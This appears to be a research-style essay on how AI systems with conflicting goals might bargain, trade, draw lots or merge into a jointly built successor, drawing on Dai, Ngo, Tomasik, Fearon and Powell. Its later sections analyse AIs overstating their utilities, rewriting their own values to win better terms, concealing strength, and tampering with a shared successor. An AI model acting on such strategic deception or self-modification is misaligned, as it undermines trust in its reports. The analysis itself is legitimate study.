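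Groups with similar values may have less to offer each other than groups with very different ones. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Claudia can probably find a useful trade with either of them, but Annie and Bob want the same resources for the same kind of purpose, and they can't worship both gods in a single act.

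Two sides with linear values can still gain from trade unless they want the same things to the same degree. Clip and Tack both gained when half the pile was steel and half was brass. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect some groups to care more than others about particular places, or about having resources sooner.

Linear values may become more common as people get richer. A very rich person soon runs out of ordinary comforts to buy, so further spending goes to whatever desires are hardest to satisfy. Those desires might be altruistic, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could also want to collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves or make thousands of happy copies of themselves. They estimate that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion a year. They treat this as weak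 evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous.

If groups with linear values can gain little from trade, their starting shares of resources largely determine what they end up with. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, for example, altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear values. Without large gains from trade, they could shape only a small part of the future.

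### When each side cares about the other's share

So far, neither machine has minded what the other does with its metal. Suppose instead that each gains 1 from having the whole pile but loses *k* if the other has it, with both effects proportional to the shares. An even division and a fair coin toss are then both worth 0.5 − 0.5*k* to each machine. If *k* is 1, both are worth nothing, and if *k* is more than 1, both machines would rather throw the metal away.

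Kaczmarek and colleagues describe such a case. Jane wants to donate her savings, and she is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She should pay for fertility treatment according to the first view and contraception according to the second. Let *f* and *c* be the fractions of her savings she gives to each, and *m* the fraction she spends on bed nets against malaria. Her donation is worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the utilitarian view and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the anti-natalist view.

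If the supporters of each view control half the money, one half prevents as many births as the other half adds, and both sides value the result at 0. Neither side gains by switching to bed nets alone, because whatever the other side does, it values its own project at 10 and bed nets at only 3. A coin toss for all the money is also worth 0 to each side. But if the two sides can sign a contract, they can agree to spend everything on bed nets, which both value at 3.

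In other cases, a division and a coin toss have different values. Suppose two people inherit an island. One wants it to be a refuge for ground-nesting birds, and the other wants to fill it with cats. If they divide the land, the cats will cross the boundary and eat all the birds, so the bird lover gets nothing. A coin toss gives the bird lover an even chance of an island without cats. The cat lover does equally well on average with either option, if twice as many cats are twice as good. But if the birds could survive alongside half the cats, the bird lover might prefer the division.

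Each side can also insure itself against what the other might do later. Lloyd has an example in which two moral theories have equal shares of 100 units of a resource, and there is a 20% chance that another 100 will arrive. One theory strongly opposes the other's plans for the new units. It lets the other theory choose how to spend all the existing units, in return for control of about 75 of the new ones instead of 50. But Lloyd thinks that if the new units arrive, the agents should recalculate the deal as if they had always known this would happen, which cuts the 75 to about 55, because he doesn't want outdated evidence to bind a person who now knows better. Rival machines could hardly insure each other on these terms, because the insured machine would give up its share of the existing units and then lose most of the extra control it got in return once the new units arrived.

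A party could also use its share to harm the other on purpose. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of a division. Suppose Tack gains 1 unit of utility from each tonne it uses and loses 20 for each tonne that Clip turns into something Tack hates. An even division of 100 tonnes gives Tack 50 units of utility. If Clip then uses 2 of its own tonnes to carry out a threat, Tack loses 40 units and is left with 10.

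MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if someone could prevent such threats, trade would lead to a very good future on most of the moral views they consider, with linear views the main exception. But they aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and they admit they haven't studied the problem in depth. Researchers publish little about it, partly because they worry that spreading the idea could make threats more likely. If the two machines merged into a single successor, neither would have metal to use against the other, but they could still threaten each other while negotiating the successor's weights.

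## When one shared plan beats both lottery and division

Suppose Clip and Tack have two regions to share instead of a pile of identical metal. Region 1 can yield 10 crates of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks, and region 2 can yield 2 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. A machine that controlled both regions would make 12 crates of its own product.

| Arrangement | Clip expects | Tack expects |
|---|---|---|
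| A fair coin for both regions | 6 | 6 |
| Half of each region for each machine, without trade | 6 | 6 |
| Half of each region for each machine, followed by trade | 10 | 10 |
| A successor with equal weights | 10 | 10 |

The successor uses each region for the product that suits it best, so both machines prefer the successor to the coin flip and to the plain division. But a division gives them the same result if they can trade. Clip's half of region 2 yields only 1 crate of paperclips, and Tack's half of region 1 yields only 1 crate of thumbtacks. If they swap these halves, each gives up 1 crate and gains 5.

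A shared plan can beat both alternatives even when one side is stronger. The successor makes 10 crates of each product as long as Clip's weight is between one sixth and five sixths. If the machines divide the regions instead, switching to 10 crates of each product benefits both of them whenever Clip starts with between one sixth and five sixths of each region. Nash bargaining leads to that plan if Clip's share is between 28% and 72%. Trade is safer than a blended utility function for a very weak party, though. Tack would get at least 1.2 crates if it started with a tenth of each region, but nothing if the successor put a weight of 0.9 on paperclips.

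The blend's main advantage here is that it avoids the effort of trading, which was Dai's reason for merging. One swap between two regions takes little effort. With thousands of sites, the machines might have to bargain over each one, and each machine could understate how much it valued the sites it wanted most.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes the same kind of exchange on a larger scale. One faction wants paperclips, so it needs planets for their iron and carbon. Another wants to simulate flourishing minds, so it needs stars for energy. Whatever their odds of winning a fight for the universe, both can gain by swapping planets for stars.

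People with different moral views can make similar trades without merging. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the trade, and both think the trade makes the world better.

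### Compromises between value systems

Tomasik's main example is a contest between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most of their habitat disappears. Each side has an even chance of winning complete control. Both value victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each side.

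The welfarists could propose removing 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. The plan would keep the large animals and some of every species. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as a complete victory, in which case both sides would get 60 for certain. Some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals in place of real ones, although Tomasik thinks the robots would probably suffer to some degree too.

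Splitting the land in half would capture only part of this gain, because the ecologists would preserve the insects in their half and the welfarists would remove the elephants from theirs.

Tomasik illustrates the possible deals with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − *a*²/100 when the welfarists get *a*. Both sides can get about 61.8 on this curve. But a successor that weighted both utilities equally would give the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75, because that outcome has the highest total. The welfarists would then do no better than by fighting. To give both sides 61.8, the successor would need a weight of about 0.55 on the welfarists' utility. If the ecologists instead had an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik finds that the Nash solution would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from a fight.

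He also imagines a robotics company with a training method that works very well but makes its robots suffer. Campaigners want to ban it. The two sides agree that the company may use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses that matter most to it, and most of the suffering stops.

In another example, one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and someone finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples. The staple AI has no reason of its own to do this. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of metal, the paperclip AI has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight, and each crate of staples can hold 0.3 crates of paperclips at no extra cost. If the AIs fight, the expected output is about 67 crates of paperclips and 33 of staples. Both do better if they cooperate, put paperclips inside the staples, and use between 33 and 48 tonnes of metal for staples.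 The staple AI can therefore ask for more metal than its odds of winning would suggest.

Tomasik first considers a simpler rule, which adds up these AIs' goals in proportion to their power. He takes this to mean that if the paperclip AI has twice as much power, two thirds of the resources go to paperclips. But as with Clip and Tack, a successor that maximised the sum would make only paperclips, unless the staples could hold enough paperclips to make up the difference.

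When two sides both have linear values, even a plan that both consider perfect only doubles what each would expect from a fair coin toss, which already gives each side half of its best possible result on average. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

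### A good that everyone values a little

Forethought finds much larger gains when many people share a minor goal. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or to create something everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. Each person values the private good a thousand times as much as the common good.

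Suppose a million people each own one galaxy. A galaxy used for the common good is worth 1 to everyone, and a galaxy used for one person's private good is worth 1,000 to that person. Each person gets 1,000 if they all keep their galaxies for private use, but a million if they all devote them to the common good. A lottery for all the galaxies does no better than dividing them. The winner would use them privately and get a billion, but each person has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so each expects 1,000.

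Forethought also gives a less extreme example. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, and they also care about basic comforts, which have diminishing returns. Each person gets √*x* units of utility from spending *x* dollars on basics, 0.025 units from each dollar they spend on their private good, and 5 × 10⁻¹² units from each dollar that anyone spends on the common good. Without coordination, they each spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on the private good. If they coordinate, they each spend $100 on basics and $9,900 on the common good. The table shows the expected utility per person in both examples.

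| Arrangement | A million people with a galaxy each | Ten billion people with $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for everything | 1,000 | 250 |
| Division | 1,000 | 260 |
| Shared spending on the common good | 1,000,000 | 505 |

The gain is much smaller in the second example because each person values the private good 5 billion times as much as the common good, and there are only twice that many people.

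Maximizing a weighted sum can lead to the shared plan without bargaining over individual galaxies. If the weights add up to one, a galaxy spent on the common good scores 1, and a galaxy spent on someone's private good scores 1,000 times that person's weight. The successor therefore chooses the common good unless one person has more than a thousandth of the total weight.

With only two parties, the common good has to be much more attractive. At equal weights, each party must value it more than half as much as its private good, so two rivals with a very slight shared interest gain nothing from it. Purple paperclips meet this threshold if Red and Blue each value a purple crate 0.7 times as much as a crate in their own colour.

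Two rivals may both gain more from funding a cause they both support than from fighting each other. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should redirect some of their opposing spending to a cause they both like. Tomasik had heard of couples who agreed not to vote because their votes would cancel out, but not of any organisation that had made a similar agreement about donations.

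### Why a division with trade may fall short

In the example with two regions, division and trade gave the same result as the blend. They may not do so for the million galaxy owners, because each would rather let the others contribute. If everyone else devotes their galaxy to the common good, an owner who does the same gets 1,000,000, while one who keeps their galaxy gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999.

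Trades within small groups don't help either. If two people agreed to give up their private goods, each would lose 1,000 and gain 2. An agreement benefits its members only if it covers more than a thousand people.

The parties could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could then benefit by staying out, but a single refusal, even a mistaken one, would stop the deal. If the contract needed only 90% of the parties, it could still take effect despite some refusals, but each party would have a reason to leave the signing to others.

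Forethought models the second kind of contract with a thousand people who value a dollar of the common good as much as a cent of their private good. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1. With 900 signers, the $900 raised is worth $9 to each of them. Nobody signs in one equilibrium, and in another each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, which is enough for the contract to take effect only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value the common good at a thousandth of a percent of their private good, each signer would get $900 of value for $1, but the contract would succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts.

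Future agents might also be able to change their own values. If they expected such a contract, they could stop caring about the common good to avoid being asked to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax people to fund common goods, and is unsure whether any voluntary scheme would work.

A successor that already controlled everyone's resources could do the same as this government. But a million parties would first have to agree to build it, and each would prefer to keep its galaxy while the others merged. Two parties don't have this problem, because either one's refusal ends the deal. If Red wouldn't help make purple paperclips, Blue would make blue ones, and neither would gain.

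These results also depend on people's preferences. Forethought notes that many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good it does, so coordination wouldn't persuade them to give more. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group that is more like them. Suppose there are ten billion people, and a billion of them are nationalists from one country who value benefits to their nation a hundred times as much as the common good. They would do ten times better by their own standards if they cooperated only with each other rather than with everyone.

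### Averaging probabilities and multiplying them

So far, each party has had a utility function and the successor has chosen the best plan it could find. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) instead study agents that choose at random, with better options more likely. They ask whether a neural network could contain several smaller agents that all benefit from acting together. They represent each agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability.

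Suppose Ann and Bob order dinner together. Alone, Ann orders pizza on 89% of evenings, sushi on 10% and curry on 1%. Bob orders pizza just as often, but curry on 10% of evenings and sushi on 1%. If each dish's utility is the natural logarithm of how often a person orders it, Ann's utilities are −0.12 for pizza, −2.30 for sushi and −4.61 for curry.

They could average their probabilities, which is called *linear pooling* and is the same as tossing a coin each evening to decide who orders. Or they could use *logarithmic pooling*, which raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results for each dish, and rescales them to add up to one. With equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product before rescaling. Pizza gets √(0.89 × 0.89) = 0.89, and sushi and curry each get √(0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.032. After rescaling, they order pizza on 93.4%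 of evenings.

| How they order | Pizza | Sushi | Curry | Ann's average utility | Bob's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's habits | 89% | 10% | 1% | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| Bob's habits | 89% | 1% | 10% | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Linear pooling | 89% | 5.5% | 5.5% | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 93.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | −0.34 | −0.34 |

Lee and colleagues count an agent as better off if its average utility is higher under the pool than under its own habits. By this measure, linear pooling makes both Ann and Bob worse off, while logarithmic pooling makes both better off. Logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities, so any dish that one of them dislikes becomes much less likely and pizza becomes more likely.

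Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make every agent better off in this sense. Logarithmic pooling can when there are at least three outcomes, but not when two agents with different habits choose between only two. Suppose the only dishes are pizza and sushi, and Ann orders pizza on 90% of evenings and Bob on 60%. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling results in pizza on about 79% of evenings, which is better for Bob but worse for Ann. Even with more outcomes, some groups of agents can't all gain, whatever their weights.

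Part of this carries over to ordinary utilities. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so a logarithmic pool scores each outcome by a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. It then picks an outcome at random, with higher scores more likely, whereas an ordinary successor always picks the outcome with the highest score. Because the choice is random, the scale of the utilities also matters. Doubling Ann's utilities would make her order pizza even more often, but it would not change what an expected-utility maximiser does.

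The comparison with acting alone doesn't carry over to maximisers, which always choose their favourite option. If Ann were a maximiser, she would order pizza every evening and get −0.12, and no pool could improve on that. She gains in the example only because she sometimes orders dishes she likes less, and the pool does this less often. For the same reason, the result about linear pooling is only weak evidence against a merger by lottery. No maximiser would expect more from a lottery than from complete control, but Clip and Tack compare the lottery with a war.

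The random choice can even leave both people worse off than a lottery (linear pooling). Suppose Ann orders sushi on 98% of evenings and Bob orders curry on 98%. Ann orders curry and pizza on 1% each, and Bob orders sushi and pizza on 1% each. Linear pooling orders pizza on 1% of evenings, but logarithmic pooling orders it on almost 5%, although neither likes it. Their average utility is −2.42 each under logarithmic pooling, compared with −2.34 under linear pooling. A successor that always maximised the sum of their utilities would never order pizza.

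### How good the shared option has to be

The examples of the two regions, the common good and the pizza each include an option that does fairly well for every party. Pizza is the easiest case because it is everyone's favourite. In the others, one can check whether the option is good enough by scoring each party's best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0, adding up the parties' scores for the option, and comparing the total with that of a lottery. A lottery that gives the winner its best outcome and everyone else their worst always has a total of 1.

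| Shared plan | Score for each party | Number of parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region makes the product that suits it | 0.83 | 2 | 1.67 |
| The ecologists and welfarists compromise | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Red and Blue make purple paperclips, worth 0.7 to each | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A million people fund the common good | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| The factory alternates between products | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

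This extends Zeckhauser's condition to any number of parties. No such lottery is better for everyone if the total is above 1, but at least one is if the total is below 1, as it is for the factory. When all the parties get the same score, the total is also how many times better the plan is for each of them than a fair lottery. The plan is therefore 20% better for the ecologists and welfarists, and a thousand times better for the galaxy owners.

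## Whether each arrangement can be verified and kept

Suppose Clip and Tack have agreed on 58 crates for Clip and 42 for Tack, when a war would be worth 48 crates to Clip and 32 to Tack. They could build a successor with instructions to make those amounts, draw lots at 58-42 odds, or split the metal. Each machine can expect the same number of crates in all three cases, but it has to trust the other in different ways.

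| Arrangement | What the machines have to check | Who might break the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | Its program, once, while they build it | Either machine, before handing over its metal |
| Lottery | That the draw is fair and the loser can't keep its metal | The loser, after the draw |
| Division | That each can defend its share, for as long as the division lasts | Whichever machine would gain from a fight, at any time |

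### Building the successor in front of both parties

An AI that shows another AI its source code can't easily prove that it is really running that code. Dai credits Tim Freeman with a solution, in which the AI agrees to let a new machine take its place:

1. AI A names the program it claims to run.
2. A and a second AI, B, jointly monitor the construction of a new machine, and both see that it will run this program.
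3. A gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down.

B watched the machine being built, so it knows which program controls A's old resources. Dai calls this *secure joint construction* and points out that two AIs could also use it to merge. They would first bargain over the program, and then both would hand over their resources and shut down.

During the handover, Clip could wait for Tack to give up its metal and then keep its own. Dai's solution is to program the successor for this case. If only Tack hands over its metal, the successor does exactly what Tack would have done, which here means going to war. Clip then expects 48 crates instead of 58, so it gains nothing by keeping its metal.

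Dai conjectured that joint construction allows exactly the same agreements as letting AIs read each other's source code. In a simple model analyzed in a later discussion, both methods can enforce any joint plan that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Dai had originally proposed averaging the AIs' utilities and beliefs to determine what the successor should do. By the time he described joint construction, he had decided that bargaining theory was a better guide, because it ensures that each AI has a reason to merge.

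Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the technology exists. Distant AIs might struggle to monitor the same construction site, and the conditional program does nothing about metal that Clip has hidden. A defender of mergers suggested that the AIs could hand over their resources gradually, through a process in which any deviation would help the other side. A sceptic answered that almost every business deal he had seen involved some new form of cheating. The defender replied that an AI could devise a very secure process for itself. Gradual transfers seem workable for metal both machines can see, but it's less clear how they would deal with a hidden stockpile.

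Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors on pooled probabilities, objected that joint construction works only if the program contains an explicit utility function. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, both AIs can watch every number go into the successor and still not know what it will try to do. Dai thought that AIs might be able to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then optimise for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He also expected AIs with separable values to outcompete the rest, because they could merge more easily.

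Ngo sees some support for this in human history. Companies have a fairly explicit goal, shareholder value, and can merge through acquisitions. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the rulers' relatively simple interests stood in for those of their countries. Dai worries that this advantage would push humans, and AIs acting for them, to simplify their goals before they understand them. Ngo is more optimistic, partly because most existing agents would not want simpler goals and so have a reason to coordinate against the pressure.

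### Overstated utilities

Joint construction can show that the successor will maximise the agreed function, but not that the parties were honest when they agreed on it.

Suppose Clip falsely claims to enjoy fighting, so that a war would seem to be worth 58 crates to it instead of 48. The Nash rule starts from what each machine would get without a deal. With 58 for Clip and 32 for Tack, 10 crates are left to share evenly, so Tack gets 37 and Clip gets 63, which is 5 more than Clip would have got by telling the truth.

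Tack could demand proof. Clip might then change itself so that it really enjoys fighting, and use Freeman's procedure to show that it runs a program with this preference. Clip still gains by its original goal, because 63 crates are better than 58. Ngo raised this objection using the example of an AI that demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. Even if this claim starts as a lie, the AI may benefit from making it true, and the procedure would then seem to prove that it had always been true.

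If both machines do this, they can destroy the deal. Suppose each now values a war at 11 crates more than before. Clip then needs at least 59 crates and Tack at least 43, but they only have 100 to share. So they go to war, which gives Clip an expected 48 crates and Tack 32.

Dai replied that the AIs should agree on a way to find out each side's real values, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained. The merger should depend on those values, not on the utility functions the AIs report or even the ones they currently have. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's values anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI can put as much effort into deception as the other puts into detecting it. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable might not settle the matter, since a real change of values can look the same as better concealment. Ngo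 added that if the AIs did have a reliable way to learn each other's values, they wouldn't need joint construction to prove them.

Another suggestion was that AIs might develop ways to reveal their internals if the other side did the same. The United States and the Soviet Union are said to have knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, because a spy could report that a false alarm wasn't the start of an attack. Mutual inspection seems more promising for catching an AI that simply lies, while training records would matter more if an AI had already rewritten itself. Neither would help much if an AI had planned for the negotiation from the beginning and its designers had built it to enjoy fighting.

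The machines can also misrepresent their strength. Fearon argues that this is one of the two main ways rational states end up at war, because leaders know things about their own forces that their rivals don't and can gain by bluffing or keeping secrets. If Clip has a secret weapon, it deserves better terms, but showing Tack the weapon might make it useless. Tack could promise in advance to give Clip a larger share if an agreed test confirmed the advantage, but Clip reveals something just by asking for the test. The machines would also need a neutral inspector with access to everything, and building one that both trusted might be nearly as hard as building the successor.

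These problems affect lotteries and divisions too, because the odds and the shares come from the same bargain. But once the machines have agreed on shares, each can use its metal as it likes without reporting anything more. A successor with a blended goal has to know how much each machine values every possible use of the metal, so the machines have more to lie about.

### After one side loses the draw

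States have often fought over things they could have settled by lot or by payment, so the study of war offers a test of whether agreements like these can hold. Fearon's examples of possibly indivisible issues include which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon says this would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. Payments have sometimes settled disputes over territory. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Nationalism later made such deals harder.

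Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could cause a war between rational states, but thinks the obstacle to a settlement is usually something else, such as domestic politics. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility can't explain a war even in principle. Suppose two states want a territory that they can't divide. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. If the whole territory is worth 1, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the first state and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the second. A lottery with the same odds is worth *p* and 1 − *p*, so both prefer it whenever war destroys anything.

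Powell notes that this also holds for states that like risk. The lottery is as much of a gamble as the war, but its winner gets an undamaged prize. His argument therefore covers Dai's AIs, which each need 60% of the universe and would reject an even split.

If both sides agree on the odds, the mathematics proves that a better agreement exists. Powell concludes that states fail to reach it because they can't commit to keeping it, but that doesn't establish what went wrong in any particular case. In the dispute over the Spanish throne, for example, the conventions Fearon mentions may have ruled out a lottery before anyone had to worry about whether the loser would accept the result.

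Still, whoever loses the draw has a reason to fight. A losing Tack would get nothing by keeping its word but expects 32 crates from a war, and a losing Clip would give up the 48 it expects from one. Both can foresee this, so a promise to respect the draw is worthless unless something enforces it. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute, where arbitration is cheaper than going to court but does the parties little good if the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway.

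The machines can solve this by giving up their metal before the draw. They could jointly build a successor that holds all the metal, makes the draw, and then adopts the winner's goal. A lottery therefore needs much the same verification as a blend, although a program that makes only paperclips or only thumbtacks might be easier to check than one that weighs the two against each other.

They could also draw for one tonne at a time, which makes each loss small. If Tack loses the first tonne, it can still expect about 42% of the other 99, or 41.6 tonnes, which is better than a war. Each machine has about a 2% chance of ending the series with less than it would have expected from fighting. A machine with an unusually long run of bad luck could still decide to fight, and the method doesn't work if the prize can't be divided.

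### When a border stops holding

A split doesn't make one system the loser, as a lottery does, so neither system has an immediate reason to break it. It can still fail later if the balance of power changes.

Suppose Clip and Tack receive 100 tonnes of metal every year, and a war would give the winner control of the supply but permanently reduce it to 80 tonnes. Tack has a 40% chance of winning a war this year, but it is growing stronger and will have a 70% chance from next year. If Clip fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 tonnes a year. If it waits, it could get at most 100 tonnes this year. From next year, Tack could expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 tonnes a year from a war, so it won't accept less than that, which leaves Clip with at most 44 tonnes a year.

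If Clip is patient, it therefore attacks now. To prevent this, Tack would promise Clip 60 tonnes a year forever, because the 40 it would keep are better than the 32 it expects from a war this year. But both know that Tack will want to break the promise next year.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *M*1 be the total value that the rising side could secure by fighting, *M*2 the value that the other side could secure, and *B* the value of everything there is to divide. If each side values next year's metal at a fraction *δ* of this year's, bargaining fails when

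*δM*1(next year) − *M*1(now) > *B* − [*M*1(now) + *M*2(now)].

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, if *δ* is 0.95, the left side is 424 tonnes and the right side is 400, so Clip attacks. If *δ* is 0.9, the two sides are 184 and 200 tonnes, and Clip accepts a deal. If the machines are very patient and a war would destroy a fifth of the supply, the division fails when one machine's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

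Sharing out the metal can itself cause the shift if the metal is useful for weapons. Powell shows that the same condition explains wars over territory that affects future strength, and gives the Golan Heights and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis as examples of such territory. A gradual merger carries a similar risk, because a machine that has handed over half its metal is weaker than before. Both machines therefore have a reason to make their transfers in small, matching steps.

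Some trades between neighbours are hard to keep even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose Clip is impatient and Tack is patient. Both could gain if Clip took most of the metal in the early years and Tack took most of it later. But Clip would later rather fight than accept its small share, and Tack, expecting this, would refuse the trade at the start.

Each machine would also have to use resources to defend its border. Powell notes that states may choose war if deterring an enemy year after year would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. With shares of 58 and 42 tonnes a year, each machine gets 10 tonnes more than it would expect from a war. If either machine had to use more than 10 tonnes a year to guard its share, it would do better to fight. A successor that controls everything would not need to use resources this way, because it would have no neighbour.

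Real wars give this account some support. If wars happened only because each side misjudged the other, fighting should end once both have learned the truth. But 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell quotes Fearon's later observation that, after a few years, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. Before the Second World War, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. These cases suggest that misjudgement isn't the whole explanation, though they don't show that shifting power caused each war.

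### Ngo's case for keeping separate powers

If a trustworthy successor is too hard to build, the parties may prefer to keep some control. Ngo argued in 2025 that this could be rational even when it wastes resources.

Ngo compared a merger to a marriage in which each spouse makes certain decisions. They may act inconsistently when they haven't been able to talk, so they don't get the best joint results. In theory, they could do better if one spouse made every decision and gave proper weight to the other's wishes. But that spouse would have little reason to keep considering those wishes once in charge, and the other would be unwise to rely on it. He thinks countries similarly accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they can't trust anyone with total control.

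He also doubts that parties can foresee every situation their successor will face. As his linear cake example suggested, a weighted sum has no separate way to protect each side's interests if the agreed weights turn out badly. He would rather the parties bargain over a decision procedure, which they could also use in cases they hadn't foreseen. Each party should do best by following the procedure, so that nobody has to trust the others to be honest. He suggests that a coalition might use prediction markets to form its beliefs, auctions to choose its actions and voting to settle its values.

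His simplest example is the cake-sharing rule in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Clip and Tack could use it for their 50 tonnes of steel, which is better for paperclips, and 50 of brass, which is better for thumbtacks. If Clip cuts without knowing what Tack values, it can safely make two identical piles, and each machine makes 37.5 crates. If Clip knows what Tack values, it can put all the steel and just under 12.5 tonnes of brass in one pile. Tack will choose the other pile, which is enough for slightly more than 37.5 crates of thumbtacks, and Clip will make about 56 crates of paperclips. So the rule guarantees Tack half of what it could make from the whole pile, whatever Clip knows or says, but a well-informed cutter can take most of the gains.

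A critic replied that two AIs negotiating a merger should still end up on the Pareto frontier, because otherwise they could find another merger that was better for both. The critic expected realistic AIs to have a curved frontier, which they could reach with a weighted sum and no coin toss.

Ngo answered that the critic was assuming the AIs could build any successor they liked. He was interested in parties that can only combine the agents they already have, and that may be unable to create a consistent successor without giving one of themselves too much power. Dai thought Ngo might have overlooked joint construction, which would let the parties build something new. Ngo responded with his objection about uninterpretable neural networks.

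Both sides can be right about the frontier, because they have different feasible sets in mind. If the parties can't build a successor they trust, the outcomes it would have produced aren't available, and a coalition with separate powers may be the best option left. The critic's argument is then a reason for the parties to keep improving verification, since each advance may make a better merger possible.

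How much verification the machines need depends on how much they would use up by staying separate. Suppose each would have to use 5 tonnes to guard its share, leaving Clip with 53 and Tack with 37. Merging into a successor would avoid this and give them 58 and 42, but either machine might have tampered with the successor, leaving the other with nothing. Clip should agree to merge only if it thinks the chance that Tack has tampered is below 5/58, or about 9%. Tack can accept a risk of up to 5/42, or about 12%, because it has less to lose.
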